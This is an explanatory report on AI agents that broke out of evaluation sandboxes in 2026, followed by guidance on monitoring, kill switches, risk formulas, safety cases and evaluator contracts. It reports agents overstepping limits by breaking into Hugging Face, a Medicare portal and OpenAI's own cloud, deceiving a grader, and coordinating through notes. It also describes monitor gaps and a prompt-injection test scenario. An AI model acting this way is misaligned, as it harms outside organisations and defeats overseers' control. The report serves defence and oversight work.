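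The third warning was hard to miss because the server stopped working. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised user account and software that let the agents run commands. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the server's maker. These steps were sensible, but the responders treated the incident as a server fault and didn't ask what the agents would try next. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet just after midnight.

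It was presumably also unclear who could stop a run, as OpenAI has since promised to specify who decides to pause a test, isolate a system or tell an affected company. An on-call engineer who isn't sure they're allowed to halt an expensive evaluation will hesitate to do so over an ambiguous alert.

The alert that finally led to a stop came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when the same kind of general security tool detected unusual requests to OpenAI's cloud identity system. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets, took control of a machine that the package server ran on and created another administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. An intruder might be able to use such credentials to disable the sensors, so they belong somewhere the test environment can't reach.

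OpenAI caught its agents attacking its own cloud six days after their separate attack on Hugging Face had ended. If the agents had left OpenAI's cloud alone, OpenAI might have learned of the earlier attack only from Hugging Face, which had found the address of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

### Reading what the agent is doing

A network tool can detect unusual connections from a machine, but in a hacking test it is hard to infer the reason for them. The agent's written reasoning often shows its purpose much more clearly. When OpenAI reviewed its agents' reasoning after the attack, it found that the agents were "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the automated grader.

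OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but mainly used them on coding agents that its staff worked with and on its largest training runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that they didn't cover every run in which a model used tools. The company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

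The new monitoring works in stages. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the agent's reasoning and its whole sequence of actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. Most activity therefore gets only the first, lighter check. Even so, the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the runs it covers.

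Monitoring only the hacking tests would take fewer resources, but it would have missed two of the incidents in the table. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was researching medical spending, and the one that reached a chatbot in September was trying to identify a blogger.

OpenAI is also adding what it calls "deception-based tripwires". A common example is a decoy credential, a password or key that opens nothing and is placed where no permitted task would lead an agent. Any attempt to use it sets off an alarm. Decoys suit hacking tests because the alarm doesn't have to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones. OpenAI's agents tried credentials wherever they found them, so they might well have used a decoy. The tester has to put the decoy outside the practice network, or an agent could reasonably take it for part of the exercise. A decoy won't catch an agent that gets out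 without using a credential.

Monitoring can open new gaps in containment. After the July attack, OpenAI removed many of the connections out of its training environment but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. When it set its own agents to attack the remaining services, they found flaws in almost all of them that gave the agents limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Logs are of little use unless they leave the sandbox, so the service that carries them needs as much scrutiny as the package server did.

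OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents had internet access for about three days before they broke in. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the attack, when it knew what to look for, and a monitor will probably do worse on behaviour nobody has seen before. The estimate also doesn't cover how people would have responded to the alert. OpenAI's three actual warnings came 46, 14 and six days before the breach, so one more day's notice would have helped only if somebody had been readier to stop the run.

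### Who stops the run, and how fast

OpenAI's main response is a rule it announced in August. The monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page staff from the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If the staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

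Under the rule, people who want a run to continue must show that it is safe. In June the evaluation continued although nobody had done so. However, the June responders thought they understood the alert, and people in their position could still dismiss one within half an hour because "it is only a test". OpenAI is therefore also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised contact between runs. This should help because staff would have to escalate those behaviours however harmless the explanation sounded.

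The rule failed in an early case on 20 September. An agent in a training run was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. The agent used a gap in the controls on DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of websites, to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes later, and a reviewer began work three minutes after that, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The run continued for about another two and a half hours. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run should have stopped automatically, and that when it didn't, staff were confused about whether it should have been stopped.

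OpenAI had cut the time to an alert from weeks to minutes. But the response took about five times as long as the rule allows, even though the alert was correct and a person was looking at it.

When OpenAI looked further, it found other agents that had reached outside services in the same way. Its monitoring had rated some of these cases as less serious than they were. In others, Mediafax reports, the agent was assumed to have failed to get out because it didn't receive the information it requested. But its requests had already left the environment, which is a breach in a test that is supposed to be offline.

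OpenAI abandoned the training run and paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong and the second was unreliable. Other runs depended on the same assumptions, so pausing them all was reasonable, even though a few questions to a chatbot did no obvious harm. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

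In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. According to the company's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how this works. Each job gets an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. To stop the job, an operator or a monitoring system marks its number as terminated, and the software refuses all further requests. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions instead of rechecking each one.

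OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly change the code for individual jobs, and some would eventually leave the check out. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request, so an agent that crashed Control Room would cut off its own model.

A central register should also make it easier to find everything that needs stopping. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down all jobs using the research model's family, but it found another version still running, which it shut down on 29 July.

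The 35 seconds start only after the decision to stop the job. Control Room would have made almost no difference in September if people had still taken two and a half hours to decide. The more important change is that the monitoring model can now order a stop without waiting for a person, as The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports. This will sometimes interrupt a harmless job, but a wasted run usually does little harm compared with an intrusion at another company.

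Stopping a model's output doesn't undo what its agents have already done. In July, agents installed a program on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new commands every five seconds and could have kept running after the agents stopped. OpenAI also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 repositories they had used for messages. Responders need to clean up the environment before allowing another run in it, because another agent may find what was left behind, as one did with the package server's stolen signing key.

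### The Medicare breach

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent had first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another government body. It then found a flaw in the Medicare statistics portal that let anyone run commands on the server without a password. It read some internal program files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from emails and text messages released to parliament.

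The portal held national totals and no individual medical records. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the agent met several blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer". He also said the agent might have affected three other government health websites.

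OpenAI took 84 days to tell the government about the breach. For about the first 55 days, OpenAI didn't know about it because its monitoring had failed. It found the breach only in August, in a review of billions of old training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August, but OpenAI chose to wait another 29 days, until 10 September, before writing to Services Australia.

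Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account. The company now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Services Australia could have started fixing the website without a full account. When its staff checked in mid-September, the flaw was still there, so for nearly three months anyone else who found it could have used it.

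OpenAI also chose a poor way to report that its own agent had broken in. It emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws, an inbox the agency checked once a day. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, a minister admitted that the inbox could be managed better and said it tended to attract hoaxes.

The government was slow as well. Services Australia's security team saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny reports that the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing. The government's systems had also failed to detect the intrusion in June, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

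On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing cases of misaligned behaviour, along with six reports that didn't mention Medicare. The framework puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Delaying publication is reasonable because details of an unrepaired flaw help attackers, but this is not a reason to delay a private warning to the website's owner, who is the one person able to repair the flaw.

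OpenAI did much better with Hugging Face, which it contacted the day it found the stolen credentials. According to Mediafax, it has since notified dozens of other organisations and expects its review to take months. Some warnings will be late because OpenAI can't warn an organisation about a run it hasn't yet reviewed.

### Outside assessors

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models through the same kind of connection as customers. They could see how a model behaved, but could learn nothing about the developer's own sandboxes or whether anyone responded to alerts. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue for giving independent evaluators about the same access as employees, usually in the developer's offices. Inspectors already work on site at banks and nuclear plants.

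They want assessors to check whether monitoring covers all the important agent activity, whether it reliably flags harmful behaviour and whether staff handle the flags properly. Assessors should also test whether agents can get around their restrictions. Checking how staff handle flags may be the most useful of these, because OpenAI failed at this in both June and September, and no test of the model alone would have revealed those failures.

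In the first assessment of this kind, in March 2026, METR found previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. In the second, METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, with only six days on site. They couldn't question the model that had led the attack or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They could say a good deal about why the agents acted as they did, but these limits made it harder to check OpenAI's account of its own defences.

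In November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, the same week California sued it over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

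Going by these descriptions, none of the four is mainly assigned to try to break out of the sandbox. This is surprising, since the September incident began with a hole in the network controls and OpenAI's own agents later found many more. The company says these agreements are only a first phase.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a way to take serious concerns to the developer's board. Frequent checks make sense because engineers keep changing the environment. Assessors could also run unannounced drills, sending a harmless program across a boundary and timing how long staff take to stop it.

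## How to assess the risk before reducing guardrails

Before an organisation removes a control for a test, it needs to work out what could go wrong without it. Drills and outside assessors don't cover this, because they test the controls already in place. Anthropic concluded that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did to real companies from Irregular's environment. It had left them off because that was normal in a capability test, and AISI did the same. A short written assessment would at least have made somebody ask whether the practice still suited the newest models.

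Suppose a motor insurer has built an agent that reads claims, looks up policies and orders payments. Its security team wants to know how often a fraudster could succeed with a false claim by hiding instructions to the agent in an uploaded document. The model supplier's filter blocks most documents of this kind before the agent sees them, so the team asks to switch the filter off for 5,000 runs. For this invented test, the completed form might look like this:

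| Question | The insurer's answer |
|---|---|
| What must the test measure? | The share of false claims the agent pays when a document contains hidden instructions |
| Which control prevents that? | The supplier's document filter |
| What can the environment reach? | The model, an invented claims database and a dummy payment service |
| How did the team check isolation? | A tester and a second agent each spent a day trying to get out |
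| What replaces the filter? | A network block on all other addresses, and live monitoring |
| When must a run stop? | If the agent tries an unlisted address or a decoy password, or if the logs stop |
| Who approves the test? | The head of claims and the security lead, either of whom can refuse |
| When does the approval expire? | After 5,000 runs or 30 days, whichever comes first |
| What triggers an earlier review? | A new model version, tool or data source, or any change to the network |

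### Filling in the form

The first answer should be a quantity that the test will measure. If the team wrote "how safe the agent is", almost any control could seem to be in the way. With a precise question, the team can see that only the filter is in the way, so the agent's system prompt and payment limits can stay on. The team should also try a few dozen documents with the filter on. If most of them get through, it may not need to switch the filter off.

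Assessors should list what the environment can reach by inspecting the machines, because a diagram shows only the intended design. METR's *Isolation Levels*, a guide to the software METR uses to run evaluations, describes a good way to keep that list short. Every sandbox starts with no internet access. In the stricter of two settings, only the person launching the evaluation, not the task, can allow outside access, either to named addresses or to the whole internet. METR tells users to begin with one small run and to check what the sandbox can reach before a sensitive test.

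The insurer could easily overlook tools that run on the model supplier's computers, such as web search. The sandbox's network rules don't apply to them, so an agent in a sealed sandbox could still send out part of a claim as a search query. METR advises treating any such tool as internet access. The list should also include the services that handle logins and logs, since OpenAI's agents found flaws in almost all of the ones OpenAI had kept. Masked customer records belong on the list too, because they usually remain personal data. For each password or key in the environment, the team should write down what it gives access to.

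The insurer should then test every machine and credential for a connection, check for the common container mistakes in SandboxEscapeBench, and have a capable agent try to escape. The tester needs a clear definition of success, such as reading a marked file on the host. METR warns that a gVisor sandbox can look badly protected from the inside because it imitates sensitive parts of Linux that an ordinary container locks. An agent that alters one of these imitations hasn't changed anything on the host.

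A replacement control should limit the harm that the missing one used to prevent. The insurer's filter kept hostile instructions away from an agent that can pay people, so the dummy payment service is a better replacement than stricter passwords for the testers. METR does something similar when a task needs a graphics processor, which its hardened sandboxes can't provide. The task then runs in an ordinary container, and if it also involves untrusted code, METR asks for other safeguards, such as no internet access, closer monitoring or a person who approves actions. Without such safeguards, the task should run on dedicated machines.

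The conditions for stopping should be events that software can detect, such as the loss of monitoring or the discovery that the task is impossible, so that nobody has to argue about whether they have been met. The team should also decide in advance when a problem in one run should stop all the others. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts in its July review, which was the right decision even though most of the evaluations were probably harmless.

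AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes its documentation as a basis for case-by-case decisions by "senior responsible owners and technical leads". Two approvers make sense because they know different things. At an insurer, for example, the head of claims knows what a wrong payment would cost, while the security lead knows how the sandbox works. Neither should be the person whose deadline depends on the test, so a small company may have to borrow someone from another department.

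An approval without an expiry date tends to outlast the reasons for it. AISI reasonably accepted open internet access for weaker models, but the approval remained in force when stronger ones arrived. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the risk reports on its most capable models, and may run lighter evaluations when a model changes. Six months is too long for a sandbox approval, since SandboxEscapeBench's first results were out of date within two months of publication.

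### Estimating the number of incidents

A simple formula shows how the controls combine:

**Expected incidents = runs × chance of an out-of-scope attempt × chance that containment fails × chance that monitoring does not stop it in time**

An out-of-scope attempt occurs when the agent tries to affect something outside the test at some point in a run. Each later probability assumes the previous step has happened. For example, containment can fail only if the agent tries to get past it.

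Suppose the insurer's agent makes such an attempt in 1 of every 10,000 runs with its guardrails on, and in 1 of every 100 with the filter off. The hundredfold difference is invented, but about the size of the effect OpenAI measured in preliminary experiments with a production prompt and harness. Suppose also that containment fails in 1% of attempts.

| Set-up for 5,000 runs | Expected attempts | Containment fails | Monitoring misses | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one |
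|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails on, no monitoring | 0.5 | 1% | All | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| Filter off, no monitoring | 50 | 1% | All | 0.5 | 39% |
| Filter off, with monitoring | 50 | 1% | 1 in 10 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Filter off, better sandbox, no monitoring | 50 | 0.01% | All | 0.005 | 0.5% |

With the filter off and no monitoring, each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an incident. The chance that all 5,000 runs pass without one is 0.9999^5000, or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of at least one incident. A sandbox that contains the agent 99% of the time isn't nearly good enough when the agent tests it 50 times, because the chance of at least one failure is also about 39%.

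To make up for the lost filter, the sandbox alone would have to be 100 times more reliable, failing only once in 10,000 attempts. If monitoring stopped nine in ten of the remaining incidents, the sandbox would still have to be ten times more reliable than before.

Doing fewer runs is often the easiest way to reduce the risk. With 500 runs instead of 5,000, the chance of an incident falls from 39% to about 5%, the same reduction as the monitoring provides. The insurer would lose some precision. If the agent pays 20% of the false claims, the insurer could normally measure that share to within about 3.5 percentage points with 500 runs, compared with about 1.1 with 5,000. A team that only wants to know whether the agent has a serious problem doesn't need the larger test.

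The monitoring figure has to account for how reliably people respond to alerts. If the software detects 95% of incidents and staff act in time on 95% of its alerts, together they stop about 90% of incidents. Whether staff act in time depends on how quickly the agent can do harm. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new monitoring. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, which would have given staff plenty of time. But an insurer's agent could order a payment in seconds, so an alert 30 minutes later would be too late to stop it. The insurer would have to hold each payment until a check was complete.

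The formula counts incidents regardless of severity. One email to a former customer and the theft of the whole claims database would each count as one incident, so the team should also write down the worst thing an escaped agent could do.

### Why the factors are linked

The simplest way to use the formula is to multiply the average of each factor. This can understate the risk, because a more capable model may both try to get out more often and find more ways to do it. Suppose the insurer divides its 5,000 runs equally between two models. The older one makes an out-of-scope attempt in 0.1% of runs and gets past containment in 0.1% of attempts, while both figures are 1.9% for the newer one. The averages are still 1% and 1%, which give 0.5 expected incidents and a 39% chance of at least one. But the newer model alone should cause about 0.9 incidents, which raises the chance of at least one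 to about 60%.

The length of a run also matters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. When OpenAI staff used a long-horizon model internally, they saw new kinds of failure that existing evaluations hadn't caught, and OpenAI paused access. An attempt rate from ten-minute runs is therefore weak evidence about overnight runs, when the agent has more time to look for a weakness and to become frustrated with its task.

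Agents in different runs can also share discoveries. Suppose the 50 expected attempts come one after another, and the first agent to find a way out leaves a note that lets every later attempt succeed. The chance of at least one incident is still 39%, but the expected number of incidents rises from 0.5 to about 11. OpenAI's agents left each other such notes on the package server.

A 1% chance that containment fails can also describe two different sandboxes: one where each attempt has its own 1% chance of success, and one where there is a 1% chance that somebody has left the connection open, in which case every attempt succeeds. Over 50 attempts, both have an expected 0.5 incidents, but the second has only about a 1% chance of any incident and then produces around 50. Irregular's environment was like the second sandbox after the mistake had happened, since anyone who tried the connection would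 have found it open. Testing the connection before the run takes very little effort and deals with this kind of risk, but it does almost nothing about subtle flaws that each attempt might find.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Published rates are a poor guide to a new test. AISI found out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, while Anthropic's first review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006. The first rate is nearly 2,000 times the second. The two organisations counted different things, and AISI's agents had a hard task and open internet access. Even so, an insurer choosing a rate for the formula couldn't tell which is closer to its own case.

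Even the count of incidents can be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first review missed the January incident because the AI agents searching for relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Claude then reviewed 9.2 million transcripts in a wider search. Few organisations could afford a search of that size, and most would have stopped after the first count.

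Rates also depend on the task. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one test. Anthropic had designed that test so that the agent couldn't finish its task without escaping. In 5,000 such runs, a tester should expect about 75 attempts. The rate may be much lower for solvable tasks, but testers sometimes set impossible tasks by mistake.

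A team can measure its own rates, but establishing low ones takes many trials. If an agent fails in all 300 of its attempts to break out, the team can be 95% confident, by the statistical rule of three, that the true chance of success is at most about 1%. To show at the same confidence that the sandbox fails no more than once in 10,000 attempts, the team would need about 30,000 failed escape attempts in a row. The result would apply only to that agent and that version of the sandbox. Most organisations would therefore find the hundredfold improvement that could replace the filter hard to build and impossible to demonstrate.

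When the numbers are uncertain, the team can calculate the risk for a wide range of values. If the attempt rate might be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the insurer's chance of an incident without monitoring is anywhere from 5% to over 99%. If the team would refuse the test even at 5%, it doesn't need a better estimate. If the decision depends on where the true value falls in the range, the team should assume the worse end or change the test.

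When there is no basis for even a range, the safest method is to set the unknown chance to 100%. The insurer would assume that the agent will try to get out, then ask what would stop it. If nobody has tested the sandbox, the insurer should assume that containment fails too and ask what the agent could do next. If the sandbox has invented claims, a dummy payment service and no route off the machine, the agent might just wreck a computer the team was going to erase anyway. If there is a live connection to the bank, the potential harm would be unacceptable, and the team would have to remove the connection or keep the filter on and accept a less informative result. AISI now similarly recommends that evaluators assume a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and limit in advance how far it could get.

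The formula is still useful for comparing options in these cases. The insurer may not know its chance of an incident to within a factor of ten, but it can be fairly sure that a tenth as many runs will produce about a tenth as many incidents, as long as the runs can't share discoveries.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough under stated conditions. Nuclear and offshore oil operators have written them for decades. The form describes the insurer's test, and a safety case would explain why its answers are good enough.

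The insurer's case might start with the claim that the test won't affect any real customer or outside company. The team would argue that the agent can't reach either, and that if it could, somebody would stop it before it did harm. Results from the connection tests and escape attempts would support the first argument, and response times from a drill in which a harmless program crossed the boundary would support the second. The team would also list its assumptions, for example that nobody changes the network during the test and that the supplier's web search stays off. The approval lapses if any of these assumptions turns out to be false.

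This structure helps a reviewer find a missing piece. Singh and colleagues propose that a claim can be no stronger than its weakest necessary evidence. A test with excellent logs, a careful prompt and an unchecked network might pass if a team averaged the scores of its controls, but it would fail under this rule. They also want the apparatus to record the risk that remains after all the controls. For the insurer, that might include an unknown flaw in the virtual machine.

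OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to staff use, and from staff use to public use. The evidence differs at each stage. During training, when OpenAI is less certain how the model will behave, it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring. Once people use the model for real work, it needs wider access, so OpenAI depends more on the model's own conduct. According to Raj, every OpenAI research job that runs agents must now link to an approved safety case. If an assumption fails, as the assumption of no internet access did in September, these links should help staff find the other jobs that depend on it.

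A safety case can also give false confidence, because the people who write it usually want the test to go ahead and so tend to collect evidence that the sandbox holds. The insurer should ask somebody else to write a page on how the test could go wrong, and the approvers should read that page first. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi called OpenAI's proposal for safety cases in training far better than current practice if the company fully implements it, but wasn't sure it would be enough. That seems fair, because a safety case doesn't restrict the AI itself, and its value depends on whether somebody is willing to reject a weak one.

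### Contracts with outside evaluators

When an outside company runs the test, the contract should give each task to one party. The evaluator builds the environment, so it should be responsible for the network settings, the names and lifetimes of the targets, and the records of each run. The customer chooses the model and which guardrails to remove, so it should be responsible for those choices and for the wording of the prompt. Isolation testing is the exception. Both parties should do it, because repeating a connection test takes minutes. Anthropic said it was approaching its fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a good attitude for both parties.

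Most contracts cover only the test at hand, but a fault may come to light much later and in somebody else's test. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary written after the Irregular incidents, proposes three terms to deal with this:

- The evaluator keeps a dated record of every run. It shows the version of the environment, the network rules actually in force, the targets, the model and its safeguards, and whether other customers shared the system.
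- The evaluator warns the customer about any serious defect in an environment the customer's runs used, even if it found the defect while working for someone else.
- The customer can ask the evaluator to check which of its past runs used the faulty configuration.

These terms would have helped all four developers that used Irregular. They would also have put some pressure on Irregular to keep good records, because an evaluator can't answer the third request without them. SC Media notes that logs expire and that the people who run a test may not know how the environment was configured. The contract should therefore say how long the evaluator keeps its records. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so three months would be too short, and a year seems a sensible minimum.

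The law firm Lowenstein Sandler recommends that an organisation pull its existing logs and check whether it can reconstruct an agent's instructions, tools, credentials, outside contacts and approvals. A customer could ask an evaluator to do this for one old run before signing a contract. If the evaluator needs a week, the customer can't rely much on its promise to check past runs.

The contract should also specify who warns an outsider whose system the agent has entered, and how quickly. Irregular wants the parties to agree before an incident on how to share transcripts and other forensic evidence. They would then not have to negotiate confidentiality while the outsider's system is still exposed. After an incident, the evaluator should give each promised repair a date, a named owner and a way to check it. Irregular's public account had none of these, and Alan Woodward told The Record that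 nothing in it was "falsifiable by an outside reader".

A large AI developer can probably obtain such terms, but an insurer buying one test has less bargaining power. Obtaining them may be easier if the whole industry adopts them. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, and a standard contract for evaluators would be a useful early project.

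### Legal duties before release

Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they go on the market or into service. Other EU law still applies, so the insurer must follow the GDPR if it tests with real claims. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. If the insurer lets the agent handle a few hundred real claims as a trial, it can no longer rely on the exclusion.

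Article 60 adds conditions for testing many high-risk systems in the real world outside a regulatory sandbox. These include a testing plan approved by the authorities, in most cases informed consent from the people involved, and a way to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A motor claims agent probably isn't high-risk, but a system that sets prices for life or health insurance is. An agent that accidentally gets out of a laboratory test doesn't fit the definition of real-world testing well, because nobody meant to test it there, but the intrusion may still break other laws.

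Developers of the most capable models can voluntarily follow the general-purpose AI code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories should assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The code also requires, with some exceptions, that signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues).

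California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, so some duties apply before any customer has access. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. None of the break-ins of 2026 is known to have caused harm near that scale. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the definition is narrow, and a model's loss of control counts under its main provision only if somebody dies or is injured.

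OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the Californian law and the European code. In it, OpenAI says that its assessments cover released models and, in some cases, models used only internally, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. That leaves out many ordinary tests with reduced guardrails. Illinois's SB 315 goes further in one respect by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with it. The code and the state laws apply to the insurer's model supplier, not the insurer, so the insurer can't rely on them in place of its own assessment.

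### A lighter path for low-risk tests

This paperwork slows the work that makes AI safer. Developers discover dangerous behaviour by running tests with reduced guardrails, and a team that has to wait two weeks for each approval will run fewer of them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stricter security rules caused significant expense and delays to its research. Many jobs were still on hold in August, waiting to be moved to upgraded environments. OpenAI reduced the harm by moving safety and alignment work first.

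It is better to approve an environment once and use it for many tests. The insurer could build a sandbox that has no internet access, contains only invented data, holds no credentials that work elsewhere and is deleted after each run. Once the security lead has approved it, a researcher could fill in the first two lines of the form and start the same morning. For example, they could test how well the model summarises injury claims with the supplier's filter for graphic content turned off. The model needs no tools for this, so even a very bad result would only be text on a screen.

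METR reports that most tasks run unchanged in its stricter setting, which suggests that many tests could take this path and that the secure option need not be inconvenient. A researcher can also make the rules for one task stricter than the rest, but not weaker. People then need to review only the exceptions, such as tests with live internet access, real records, working credentials or an agent whose job is to attack something. The insurer's test of hidden instructions is one of these exceptions, because the team deliberately gives hostile instructions to an agent that can act on them.

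Busy researchers will be tempted to describe a test as low-risk to avoid the longer review, so software should enforce the conditions. In METR's stricter setting, a task that requires unapproved internet access fails before it starts. The conditions should also depend on what the agent can reach rather than on the subject of the test. OpenAI's agents first misused the package server while working on a spreadsheet and a protein database, and a sensible reviewer would have put both tasks on the lighter path.
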